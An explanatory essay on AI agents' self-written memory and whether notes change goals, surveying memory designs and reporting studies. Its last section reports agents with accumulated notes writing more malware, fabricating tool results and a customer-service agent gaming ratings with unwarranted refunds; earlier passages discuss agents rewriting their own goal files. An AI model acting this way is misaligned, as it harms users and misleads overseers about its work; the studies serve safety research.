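# Self-written memory and goal change in AI agents

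## What do AI agents write for their later runs, and how is it used?

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools so it can carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. Many agents also keep written notes. For example, an agent working on a piece of software may save a file about what it found, and when someone starts it again later, the program adds that file to the model's input before the work begins. The model may then behave differently even though it hasn't been retrained, because it is responding to different text.

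An agent's self-written memory, or "notes", is text that it writes in one run and reads in later ones. If the notes accumulate and affect what the agent does while the model stays the same, either the agent's goals are changing or it is only learning more about how to achieve them. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the notes contain and how the model receives them in later runs.

### Weights, context and runs

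What a language model produces next depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and in the agents discussed here they do not change during use. The context is the text in front of the model at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the actions so far and their results. It has a maximum length. A run is one use of an agent from start to finish, and when it ends the program clears the context. (Some authors call this a session or an episode.)

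A run does not change the model's weights, so without notes the next run starts with no record of it. Engineers call such a model stateless. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to relearn the directory layout every Monday and may retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

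A training episode is the stretch of behaviour for whose consequences training directly rewards or penalises a model, and it may be shorter or longer than a run. If a developer trains a coding model by scoring each finished task on whether the tests pass, one episode covers one run. If the developer scores each reply separately, an episode is shorter than a run. If the developer gives the model ten tasks in a row, lets it keep its notes throughout and scores only the final result, the episode covers ten runs, and a note from the second task can earn reward by improving the result of the tenth.

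### The write-and-read cycle

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which an agent fails three times at a coding problem. The agent fetches its records of the failures, looks for what they have in common, and writes, "I keep forgetting to handle the edge case where the input list is empty." The program stores that sentence. On the next attempt, the sentence is in the agent's context, and the agent checks for empty lists.

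Most note-keeping agents follow the same steps. The agent acts and receives feedback, perhaps from a test, a user or its own review of the work. It decides what, if anything, to record, and the program stores it. A later run then either starts with the text already loaded or finds it through a search. In a formula:

$$\text{action} = \text{policy}(\text{weights},\ \text{observation},\ \text{notes})$$

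$$\text{new notes} = \text{update}(\text{old notes},\ \text{what happened})$$

The "policy" is whatever turns inputs into actions, here the model and the program around it. The agent's actions determine what it records, and those records affect what it does next. In most of these agents, the same model writes the memory update, so its weights influence the notes too.

Du states the cycle more fully:

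$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step t, the agent receives an input x and takes an action a. The weights are θ, the memory is M, and R is the operation that retrieves the relevant part of M. The update U also takes in feedback from the environment, o, and any reward-like signal, r. In a well-designed system, U adds new entries, summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Some developers write fixed rules for managing memory (such as summarising after a set number of turns), some give the model memory tools and let it choose when to use them, and a few use rewards to train those choices.

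The remaining term, g, stands for the agent's active goals, which Du keeps separate from M. In a working agent, though, goals and notes usually reach the model as text in the same context, and some developers keep statements of purpose in files that the agent can edit. g and M may therefore not be separate in practice.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and much-copied version of the cycle. One model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written self-criticism. The next attempt starts with the last few of these criticisms in the context. On 134 text-based household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, the agent completed 130 over twelve rounds of attempts. The same agent without the criticisms stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On a question-answering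 test, written self-criticism added 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from rereading the raw record of its last attempt.

Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy as its memory together with the model's parameters, so by their definition, changing the notes changes the policy. But a policy can change without the goal changing, as when a taxi driver hears about a closed road and takes a different route to the same address. Reflexion's notes carried over only between repeated attempts at one task, while newer agents keep their notes from task to task.

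### Four forms of self-written memory

Compaction replaces a long record with a summary short enough to fit in the model's context. A line from such a summary might read, "Import script works; date parser still fails on two-digit years; user wants no new dependencies." The standard early example is *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the idea from operating systems that move data between fast memory and disk. When the context is nearly full (say, at 70%), the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what it will need. When the context is full, the program removes a batch of old messages and generates a new summary from them and the previous summary. The original messages stay in a database that the model can search.

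Compaction happens within a single run, but it leaves the model in much the same position as at the start of a new one, because it has only the summary to go on unless it looks up the originals. Each summary builds on the last, so rare details tend to drop out. Du gives the hypothetical example of an instruction from the first day of a week's work, never to call the production database directly. The instruction could be kept in the first summary and gone by the third. Du likens this to problems that people have reported with deployed assistants. Losing a rule about what the agent should do, as in this example, seems rather different from losing a fact.

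Retrieved records of past runs keep the detail that summaries lose. An example from a 2023 experiment with 25 simulated characters in a small town is "Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm." A store of such records soon becomes too large for the context, so the program has to search it. It commonly converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the records nearest to the current query. In a test by Packer and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations when it had only a summary of the past five sessions, and 92.5% when it could search the full history through MemGPT.

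Lessons and reusable skills are more general. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate notes file for each of its skills. One sample lesson is "prefer batched I/O", which means reading and writing data in groups rather than piece by piece. A skill can also be a program. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. For each new task, Voyager had GPT-4 write code, ran it, and had GPT-4 revise it using any errors and what happened in the game. Once another GPT-4 call confirmed success, Voyager stored the program, with a name like craftStoneShovel(), in a library indexed by descriptions of what each program does. When it faced a new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs and built on them.

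Without its library, Voyager took 7 rounds of prompting instead of 6 to reach wooden tools, and 29 instead of 21 to reach iron tools. It never reached diamond tools, which the full system reached in one of three attempts. Du writes that removing the library made Voyager 15.3 times slower, but in Wang and colleagues' figures, that factor compares Voyager with a different agent, AutoGPT. The library also helped AutoGPT, which had not written it. AutoGPT alone solved none of four new tasks, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once in three tries.

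Voyager even chose its own next tasks, but the researchers set its overall aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", in a prompt outside the library. The material it wrote for itself described how to do things.

Standing instruction files make that division doubtful. They enter the context at the start of every run and set out how the agent should behave and, in some systems, who it is. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people host themselves and talk to through messaging apps, has one called SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* contains lines such as "Be resourceful before asking" and ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change. On another page, OpenClaw cites advice to put high-level behaviour, tone and goals in the top layer of a model's instructions,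 and names SOUL.md as that layer.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that a self-description of this kind works more like a constitution than an aspiration, because editing it can change the agent's behaviour at once. Tallam distinguishes such edits from retraining, which changes the weights that interpret the instructions rather than the instructions themselves. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes as a safety principle that agents should be unable to edit their memories, whereas OpenClaw's design allows them to do so.

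### Storage and loading in current agents

Ordinary products now use these ideas, as their developers' documentation shows. The table covers three agents in use in 2026: OpenClaw and two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Notes | Who writes them | When the model reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: CLAUDE.md | The user, or Claude on request | Start of every session |
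| Claude Code: auto memory | Claude | First 200 lines or 25KB of an index file at the start; other files on demand |
| Codex: memories | Codex, if the user turns the feature on | In later threads |
| OpenClaw: daily notes | The agent | Today's and yesterday's on a fresh start; older ones through search |
| OpenClaw: MEMORY.md | The agent and a background process | Start of a session |
| OpenClaw: SOUL.md | The user or the agent | Start of every session |

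Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes CLAUDE.md, which holds the user's instructions, from auto memory, which holds what Claude has learned, such as build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has noticed. Claude saves what it judges would be useful in a future conversation. It can also write to CLAUDE.md, since a user can ask it to add something to the file, and a single command makes it generate the first version. After compaction, the program reads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk again, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation can disappear.

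The model can fail to follow any of this text. Anthropic describes both kinds of memory as context that Claude tries to follow but may not follow strictly. It directs users who must block an action to a separate mechanism that works whatever Claude decides. OpenAI is more cautious about relying on notes. The Codex feature is off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file, or in other documentation.

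OpenClaw goes furthest in letting notes build on notes. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the program prompts the agent to save anything important just before compaction. A scheduled process called dreaming then reviews recent material and moves some of it into MEMORY.md. The thresholds for moving material include how often the agent has recalled it and how varied the searches that found it were. A note that the agent recalls often can therefore become one that it reads at the start of every session.

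Some of these notes are written as orders. OpenClaw instructs its agent to record the user's preferences as directives, and one of its sample notes reads: "Future turns should not edit the API implementation from this thread." According to the same note, another session is designing the change, and the restriction lasts until a plan is ready. A later run could read this as information about the state of the project or as a command from an earlier run.

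### Whose notes?

A memory file can contain text from several sources. The developer may supply a template, the user may add instructions, and an attacker may try to plant text that will mislead the agent later. The focus here is on notes that the agent writes during ordinary work; memory poisoning by outsiders is a separate problem.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) draws a workable boundary around self-written memory. In its test environment, users can give the agent tasks and feedback but cannot edit its instruction files, memory or tools, so every lasting change depends on the agent's decision to write it. Users can still influence what the agent writes. If a user keeps praising quick answers, the agent's notes will probably include a preference for quick answers. It would be odd to exclude that note because a human prompted it, since the agent still chose what to keep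 and how broadly to phrase it.

One view is that the notes an agent writes for its later runs don't change its goals and only add to what it knows about pursuing them. The opposing view is that the notes are part of the goals, so an agent that rewrites its notes also rewrites part of its goals.

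## When does a change in an agent's notes count as a change in its goals?

Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent to minimise cost. A few months later, the agent's notes include the line "always put speed first", and it has begun to pay extra for next-day delivery. Neither its weights nor the company's instruction has changed. If the agent's goals lie in its weights, it has the same goals and is working from a bad note, but if the notes are part of the agent, it has acquired a goal that nobody gave it.

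"Belief" and "goal" here refer to two roles in how an agent makes a choice. A belief represents how things are, and a goal sets what the agent is trying to bring about. Whether a language model has beliefs and goals in the way people do is a separate dispute. Either way, a company can correct a false belief by supplying a fact, but supplying facts to an agent with the wrong goal only helps it pursue that goal.

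### The case that goals stay in the weights

A model's weights determine how it responds to any text it reads, including whether it treats a line as a command, a hint or an outdated remark. If two different models read "always put speed first", one may obey while the other responds that the company asked for low cost. Anthropic's warning that Claude may not strictly follow its memory files is consistent with this. On this view, the agent has one lasting goal, roughly to do what its users want, and reading a new note doesn't give it another goal because its notes are evidence about what the existing one requires.

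Deletion seems to support the same conclusion. If someone deletes the notes, the next run starts from the same weights as the first run did, so the original agent is back and arguably never went away. (Its behaviour may not return in practice, since it may have left traces elsewhere.) *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a paper about human thought, calls the intuition behind this the Naked Mind, but later rejects it. According to the intuition, the real mind is the package of abilities that a person brings to every situation, and anything easy to detach is an add-on. An agent's weights look like such a package.

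The weights may also contain a goal that the notes don't mention. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent whose files give it the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party, while the model that writes its plans has developed its own goals and slips them into the party plan. Anyone who read only the files would get the agent's goal wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this is unlikely, partly because the model has no information that its outputs control an agent. That reason looks weaker for a system like OpenClaw, whose template addresses the model as an agent with its own file to rewrite. Their other reason is that a model with fixed weights could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

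### The case that notes are part of the goals

The weights alone don't buy anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines the unit that produces a result as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where M is the model, H the program around it (including its memory), E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the task. A change to H can alter what the system does while M stays the same. In this scheme U supplies the objective. The line "always put speed first" sits in H, yet it does a job that belongs to U, and that is the main reason for thinking that the agent's goal has changed.

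Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim. In the agents they describe, beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in files, and the program gives each sentence its role by fixing how the model uses it. Their main example is the simulated town from 2023, where each character had a written backstory that set out its occupation, relationships and goals. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for votes. All the characters ran on the same model, so its weights can't explain why Sam campaigned and the neighbours didn't.

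In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a chatbot user talks to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes this quasi-agent to be a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, two conversations that run on the same weights involve two quasi-agents, and there is no obvious reason they must have the same quasi-desires.

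On this view, the deletion argument proves less than it seemed to. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing an external aid lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. Someone who loses a resolution through a head injury did have the resolution beforehand. If deleting a note brings back the old behaviour, that is evidence that the note caused the new behaviour, but it does not show whether the note was acting as a belief or as a goal.

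### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers use the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They then imagine a Twin Otto whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men hold different beliefs.

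Four features make the notebook a good candidate for belief. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote it down because he accepted it at the time. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. A standing instruction file that the agent wrote meets these criteria well because it is always in the context, while an old daily note meets them less well because the agent has to search for it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns the idea into an engineering criterion under which a store can become part of an agent's working memory when reading it takes few resources compared with a step of reasoning and the program routinely consults it.

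It is less certain that an agent accepts its notes automatically. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts it, "Otto does not fact-check his notebook." That paper, which is about people who use language models, concludes that a person who properly checks a model's answers is consulting the model and hasn't extended their mind into it. By the same reasoning, an agent that checks each note against the current state of the project is only consulting its notes.

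Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it contains an address, while his wish to see the exhibition is in his head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares an agent's external storage to a notebook and lists its contents as logs of past interactions, facts and data, all of which an agent could know. So the Otto case shows at most that an agent can have beliefs outside its weights. Clark and Chalmers mention desire only in passing, when they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might be a case of "extended desire".

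The main argument of "The Extended Mind" does carry over to goals, though. "The Extended Mind" says it would be "one step too many" to explain Otto's walk to the museum by his belief that the address is in his notebook, plus the fact that the address written there is on 53rd Street. It is simpler to say he believes the museum is on 53rd Street. Similarly, one could explain the purchasing agent's behaviour by a desire to obey its notes and a belief that they call for speed. If it always obeys that line, it is simpler to say it wants speed.

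Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that consulting a record is different from holding a belief. Otto's notebook affects his walk only because he reads it and forms an occurrent belief (one active in his mind at that moment). If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street whatever the page said. Being a cause of the walk does not make the notebook a belief, since the pavement is also a cause. By the same argument, an agent's note influences a purchase only through what the model computes after reading it.

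Gertler's argument applies to goals stored in the weights as well as goals stored in notes. Memories stored in the brain also affect action only by becoming active, and Gertler accepts the consequence that only occurrent (currently active) states belong to the mind in the full sense. By the same reasoning, an inactive disposition in the weights is no more part of the agent's mind than an unread note is. Anyone who uses the argument to exclude notes from an agent's goals must therefore exclude the weights too, which leaves the agent with no goals between computations.

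Weiskopf makes a more useful objection in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, arguing that real beliefs are integrated with one another and change as a person's other beliefs change, while external records don't. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, her plan for lunch nearby changes too, but Otto's note about a café near the museum stays the same until he edits it. This suggests checking whether an agent's note loses its influence once the agent learns that the reason for it no longer holds.

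### Herd's argument from belief to value

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that most of what an agent learns, such as which folder a report belongs in, only helps it pursue the goals it already has, but that some beliefs change how its values apply. Suppose an agent's core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. After reflection, it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion as a memory. The wording of its values hasn't changed, but they now apply very differently. For instance, deleting another AI system might count as harming someone.

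Herd compares this with a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. If the child already cared about animals and was only missing a fact, this could be just a change of belief. One test would be to offer the vegetarian meat grown from cells, with no animal killed. A vegetarian who eats it probably wanted to protect animals all along, while one who refuses it may have come to value avoiding meat for its own sake.

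The agent's conclusion about "people" is harder to classify, because no missing fact plainly settles whether an AI is a person. The agent is partly discovering what its value implies and partly deciding what the value means. Herd claims only that the agent's alignment changes functionally, which seems right under either description. A developer who expected the agent to protect human beings now has one that weighs the interests of AIs against those of humans. Herd also thinks it would be difficult to block such beliefs without blocking useful learning, since an agent that can store the solution to a new problem can also store a conclusion about its values.

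### Why choices alone don't separate beliefs from goals

Suppose a purchasing agent is instructed to minimise cost. Supplier A charges 100, but there is a 20% chance that an order goes wrong and costs the company another 50, so the expected cost is 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110. Supplier B charges 105 and has no such risk. The agent works this out, buys from B, and writes "prefer supplier B". In later runs, it reads the note and buys from B.

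Perhaps those later runs are still minimising cost and take the note as evidence that B is cheaper overall. Or perhaps buying from B has become something the agent pursues for itself. Let p be the chance of a loss that the agent attributes to A, and let b be the extra amount it would pay just to deal with B. It buys from B when

$$105 < 100 + 50p + b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad 50p + b > 5.$$

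An agent with p = 0.2 and b = 0, which cares only about cost, meets this condition. So does an agent with p = 0 and b = 10, which sees no risk in A and simply favours B. Watching a thousand more purchases at these prices won't distinguish them. Raising B's price until the agent switches won't either, because both agents switch at 110. That experiment measures only 50p + b, and infinitely many pairs of p and b give the same sum.

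The agent's purchases alone can't show whether a belief or a goal has changed. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four criteria for calling an internal state of a model a belief: it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, appear across different domains and guide the model's output. Goals also guide output, so the last criterion doesn't distinguish them from beliefs. Accuracy is more promising, because a belief is supposed to be true, and an agent that learns its belief is false should stop acting on it.

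### The supplier test

The test is to tell the agent that supplier B now carries the same risk as supplier A. B's expected cost rises to 105 + 0.2 × 50 = 115, while A's stays at 110. If the agent goes back to A, the note was working as a belief about which supplier is cheaper. If it stays with B, the note was working as a goal, because the agent is paying an expected 5 more just to deal with B.

Experiments on agents that learned by trial and reward have the same structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one in which an agent learned to collect apples and shields in a game where shields protected it from monsters. While monsters were present, nobody could tell whether it wanted shields for protection or for their own sake. When the researchers moved it to a setting without monsters, it kept collecting shields. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and in a setting with many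 keys and few chests, it turned out to have the goal of collecting keys as well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to avoid this mistake, because a language model can understand that spare keys open nothing. That seems reasonable when the agent knows what the keys are for. But the note "prefer supplier B" omits the reason, so an agent reading it in a later run can't tell from it whether B was safer, made better goods or belonged to a relative of the user.

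A fair test compares the same model's choices with and without the note. The tester gives it the new information several times in each condition, since a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent buys from A without the note and from B with it, the note is causing the difference. If the agent returns to A, the tester learns only that b is below 5. To detect a weaker preference, the tester can price B at 101, so that the agent stays with B if it would pay more than 1 extra for it.

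Under this test, an agent's "effective goal" is what the whole system of weights and notes works towards, as shown by its choices when its information is held equal. A note changes the effective goal if it changes those choices, even though the trained dispositions in the weights stay the same, but not if it changes only the agent's information. Neither of the two opening views is therefore right about notes in general.

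### Where the test misleads

An agent may stay with B because it doubts the news. Let q be its confidence that B has become risky. B's expected cost is then 105 + 10q, which is below A's 110 whenever q is less than one half, so an agent that cares only about cost will stay with B if it thinks the news is probably wrong. That could be sensible if the note was based on months of deliveries and the news on a single message. The tester can ask the agent for its estimate of the risk, or supply delivery records that it can check. The tester can also raise B's price to 112, so that B costs more than A even if the news is false and the agent can no longer justify buying from B by doubting the news.

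The agent may also read the note as an order from its user. This mistake would be easy to make, because "Prefer supplier B" is an imperative, and OpenClaw's agent records its user's preferences in that form. An agent that stays with B for this reason is still trying to do what its user wants but has a false belief about what that is. The way to correct the belief is to tell the agent that an earlier run wrote the note to save money and that the user doesn't mind which supplier it uses. If the agent then goes back to A, explaining its behavior requires mentioning its belief about the note. Clark and Chalmers would have called that extra step redundant, but it predicted a change that "the agent wants B" didn't.

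A model may also copy the choice in its notes out of inattention, without comparing costs. This would reflect neither a belief about prices nor much of a goal. Asking the model to calculate both expected costs before it orders should rule out this explanation. The test could also miss a real preference for B if the agent takes the tester's message as a hint and switches to A. Putting the new risk in the supplier's records, where the agent will find it during its work, would make that less likely.

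The test works by changing a fact on which the note depends, but in Herd's example, where an agent has concluded that some AIs are people, it isn't clear what fact to change. A tester could argue against the agent's reasons and see whether it changes its mind, but an argument can change an agent's values as well as its beliefs about facts. Clark and Chalmers allow that in some intermediate cases there may be no definite answer to whether a belief is present, and the same is probably true of goals.

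### Facts, methods, priorities and self-descriptions

Developers tend to sort agent memory in other ways. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, divides it by how long records last and how the agent needs to retrieve them. The resulting categories are current task state, past experience, abstracted knowledge, and lasting information about the user and the environment. A line like "prefer supplier B" could belong to any of the last three, and knowing its category wouldn't be enough to determine which role it plays. The table sorts notes by content and gives a version of the supplier test for each type.

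| Note | What the tester tells the agent | The note worked as a belief if the agent... | The note worked as a goal if the agent... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "One in five of A's orders goes wrong" | A has fixed the fault | buys from A | still avoids A |
| Method: "Get three quotes before ordering" | All suppliers now charge the same fixed price | stops asking for quotes | goes on asking for them |
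| Priority: "Always put speed first" | The deadline behind the note has passed | returns to the lowest cost | still pays for speed |
| Self-description: "I am loyal to my suppliers" | Its records show that it switches often | corrects the description | switches less often, to match it |

Notes of fact are the easiest case. The agent either accepts a correction or has some reason to doubt it. If it accepts the correction but still avoids A, that aim must have come from something other than the note's literal content. Notes about methods are usually harmless for the same reason, but the shield-collecting agent shows that an agent can keep using a method that no longer serves its purpose. The risk is probably highest when the method takes little effort, because nothing then prompts the agent to check whether it is still worth using.

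The priority is the clearest case for the view that notes can be goals. If A delivers in four days at an expected cost of 110 and another supplier delivers the next day for 130, an agent that minimises cost chooses A. The agent with the note pays 20 more for the faster delivery, even though it agrees with the first agent about every price and delivery date. The table includes a deadline because a priority may still rest on a belief about what the user needs. If the priority never depended on a deadline, the tester has no such belief to correct, and the note will keep affecting purchases until someone removes or overrules it.

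Self-descriptions are the strangest of the four, because they look like facts but can act as goals. Tallam compares such a description to a constitution, which fits the last row of the table. An agent that finds its description of a supplier is wrong can only correct the note, but if its description of itself is wrong, it can instead change its behaviour to make the note true. An agent that does this with "I am loyal to my suppliers" is treating the sentence as a goal, even though it doesn't mention one.

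### Deliberate edits and side effects

An agent edits its goals deliberately when it writes a note so that later runs will pursue something different. For example, a purchasing agent might conclude that it ought to buy differently and add "value long relationships with suppliers above price" to its standing instruction file in order to change its later purchases. Researchers have studied formally whether a rational self-modifying agent would ever choose to make such an edit.

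Goals can also change without any such choice. In March the agent writes, "Prefer supplier B, because A loses one order in five." In May it shortens this to "prefer supplier B" while tidying the file. In July B also starts losing one order in five. The agent sees this in the delivery records but still buys from B. By the supplier test it now has a goal that it didn't have in March, though it didn't set out in any of these runs to change what later runs would pursue.

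An agent might leave a note to buy from B to save later runs some arithmetic, or because it wants them to buy from B regardless of circumstances. The note may be identical in both cases, so evidence of the agent's goal has to come from the run that wrote it. A tester could let that run add a reason and an expiry date. An agent that only wants to save later runs the arithmetic loses nothing by accepting, while one that wants them to buy from B regardless has a motive to refuse. A refusal would still be weak evidence, because the agent may just be keeping its notes short.

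Many real edits will fall between accidental and deliberate goal change. An agent that updates SOUL.md, as OpenClaw invites it to, may edit the file on purpose without knowing how the new line will affect its purchases. Herd's agent stores its conclusion about "people" because the conclusion seems true, and storing it then affects the agent's values. In both examples the edit is deliberate and the goal change is a side effect. Keeping the reason next to each note should prevent many accidental changes, since a later run can then notice that the reason no longer applies. It would do little to stop an agent that meant to change its goals, because the agent could write a reason that justified the change.

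## Do agents' own notes change behaviour in ways that look like new goals?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three research teams let AI agents collect notes during ordinary work and then tested how safely the agents behaved. The models' weights did not change. In all three studies, agents with notes more often did things the same models refused or avoided without notes, such as writing malware, giving refunds nobody had asked for, and putting bank details in a message about dinner.

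An agent that used to refuse requests for malware may start granting them for reasons other than a new goal. It may be imitating what worked before, deferring to its notes because it mistakes them for orders, applying a rule too widely, or relying on a note that has lost the context in which it made sense.

### Fewer refusals after harmless work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on 50 software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then put these notes in its context and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and its rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25 points of the drop in refusals were responses that neither refused nor succeeded. The notes also helped with legitimate work, raising the share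 of problems the agent solved in a set of 50 from 46% to 60%.

However, the researchers changed two things at once. Without notes, the agent's instructions were one line describing it as a helpful coding assistant. When the researchers added the notes, they also invited the agent to learn from earlier successes and use the strategies to complete the current task. Some of the extra compliance may come from that invitation, since the current task was now to write malware. A run with the invitation but no useful notes would have shown how much the invitation contributed.

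Shao and colleagues found a similar effect in a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, using a memory system that retrieves records of past attempts. After harmless coding exercises, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. This model was much less safe than the first to begin with, so the effect doesn't depend on a model starting out almost perfectly safe.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested more models (seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and more kinds of task. The agents' notes came only from harmless tasks, such as using shopping sites and forums or moving objects around a simulated house. Of the two memory systems, one extracted reusable workflows in advance and then froze them, while the other let the agent add lessons from its successes and failures as it worked. The agents then faced harmful requests on three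 tests, two on the web and one in the simulated house.

With the frozen workflows, every model carried out more of the harmful requests on every test. On a browser test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. That test has only 100 requests, so Claude's increase is six requests and could be due to chance if taken alone. But chance is very unlikely to produce increases in all 21 comparisons.

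When the agents kept adding notes, their rates rose early and then stayed high. Zhao and colleagues continued one run for more than 800 steps, and Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to about 55%. They describe this as gradual, compounding change, but such a small rise over so many steps is little evidence that the agent kept moving further from its original goals.

### How harmless notes could weaken refusals

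Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call execution bias. An agent's notes from successful work mostly describe how to get things done, and rarely when to stop. In one household test, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It had retrieved three notes about activating key components, locating objects before moving them and breaking tasks into steps, but none of them concerned fire. The agent explained how each note would help, then planned to carry out the request.

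Annotators examined cases in which adding notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose a main cause for each. For GPT-4o on the browser test, they attributed half of the cases to generic procedures, such as opening something and then placing an object in it, and another 45% to steps that were harmless in their original setting but risky in the new one.

In the remaining 5% of cases, the notes mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. The share was much larger for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the house, at 38.9%. In these cases, the agent may have been willing to carry out the request all along, and have counted as safe only because its answer was unusable. Its notes would then have made it more competent without changing what it was trying to do.

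Another possibility is that any extra text weakens a model's refusals by making the context longer. To check this, the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each agent carried out on the browser test. Here the agents added to their notes as they worked, so the figures with notes differ slightly from those for frozen workflows.

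| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone explains little of the rise, but the number of notes does matter. Agents that retrieved more notes behaved less safely, even though each note was harmless. The researchers also estimated how strongly different parts of the prompt affected the output inside three Qwen models. The notes kept a strong influence through the models' layers, while the influence of the added instructions faded. This confirms that the models were using their notes, but it doesn't show whether the notes worked as beliefs or as goals, because the models would use them in either case.

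The comparison leaves one difference uncontrolled. In the examples they print, Zhao and colleagues asked the agent to discuss whether it would use each note and then make a plan. The longer instructions they print contain no such request. An agent that begins by explaining how its notes will help with a task has already partly accepted it, which could explain some of the drop in refusals, regardless of what the notes contained.

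The researchers let agents gather experience from 50 harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and controlled whether the resulting notes recorded refusals, completed tasks or both. Notes about completed harmful tasks made the agents less safe. Notes about refusals limited this decline in safety, but also made the agents complete fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

Imitation would produce this pattern. If agents tend to repeat the kind of action in their notes, records of acting will lead them to act and records of refusing will lead them to refuse, even on some requests where they shouldn't. Imitation is a simpler explanation than new goals because it accounts for both results with one tendency. To explain the same results with goals, one set of notes would have to give agents a goal of finishing tasks and the other an opposite goal of being cautious.

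A smaller experiment by Shao and colleagues is also consistent with imitation. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 70% of the tasks when it had a memory of earlier plans, compared with 60% without it. The difference is only three tasks, but an increase makes sense because plans for completing tasks contain few examples of giving up.

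In all of these tests, the agent did what somebody had asked. The user asked for malware or for a lit candle to be put in a cupboard, and the agent with notes was more willing to comply. Nothing suggests that the agent had an aim of its own that it would have pursued unasked. Instead, the balance may have changed between two existing dispositions, helping the user and avoiding harm.

### The agent that gave refunds for high ratings

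Shao and colleagues built a simulated customer-service agent that looks more like an agent with a new goal. One model call simulated a customer, a second chose an action such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund, and a third rated the response. The program saved the ratings and feedback, then showed the agent how often each action had succeeded, with examples. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries.

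The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted a customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. After that, it came to favour refunds whatever the request was about.

The abrupt change could come from a new belief as easily as from a new goal. Suppose that explaining a policy has earned a high rating in 30 of 50 attempts, or 60%. The agent then tries one refund and gets a high rating, so refunds have a success rate of 100%. An agent that always picks the action with the best record will switch to refunds at once. It is still pursuing high ratings, but has drawn a hasty conclusion from one case about how to get them.

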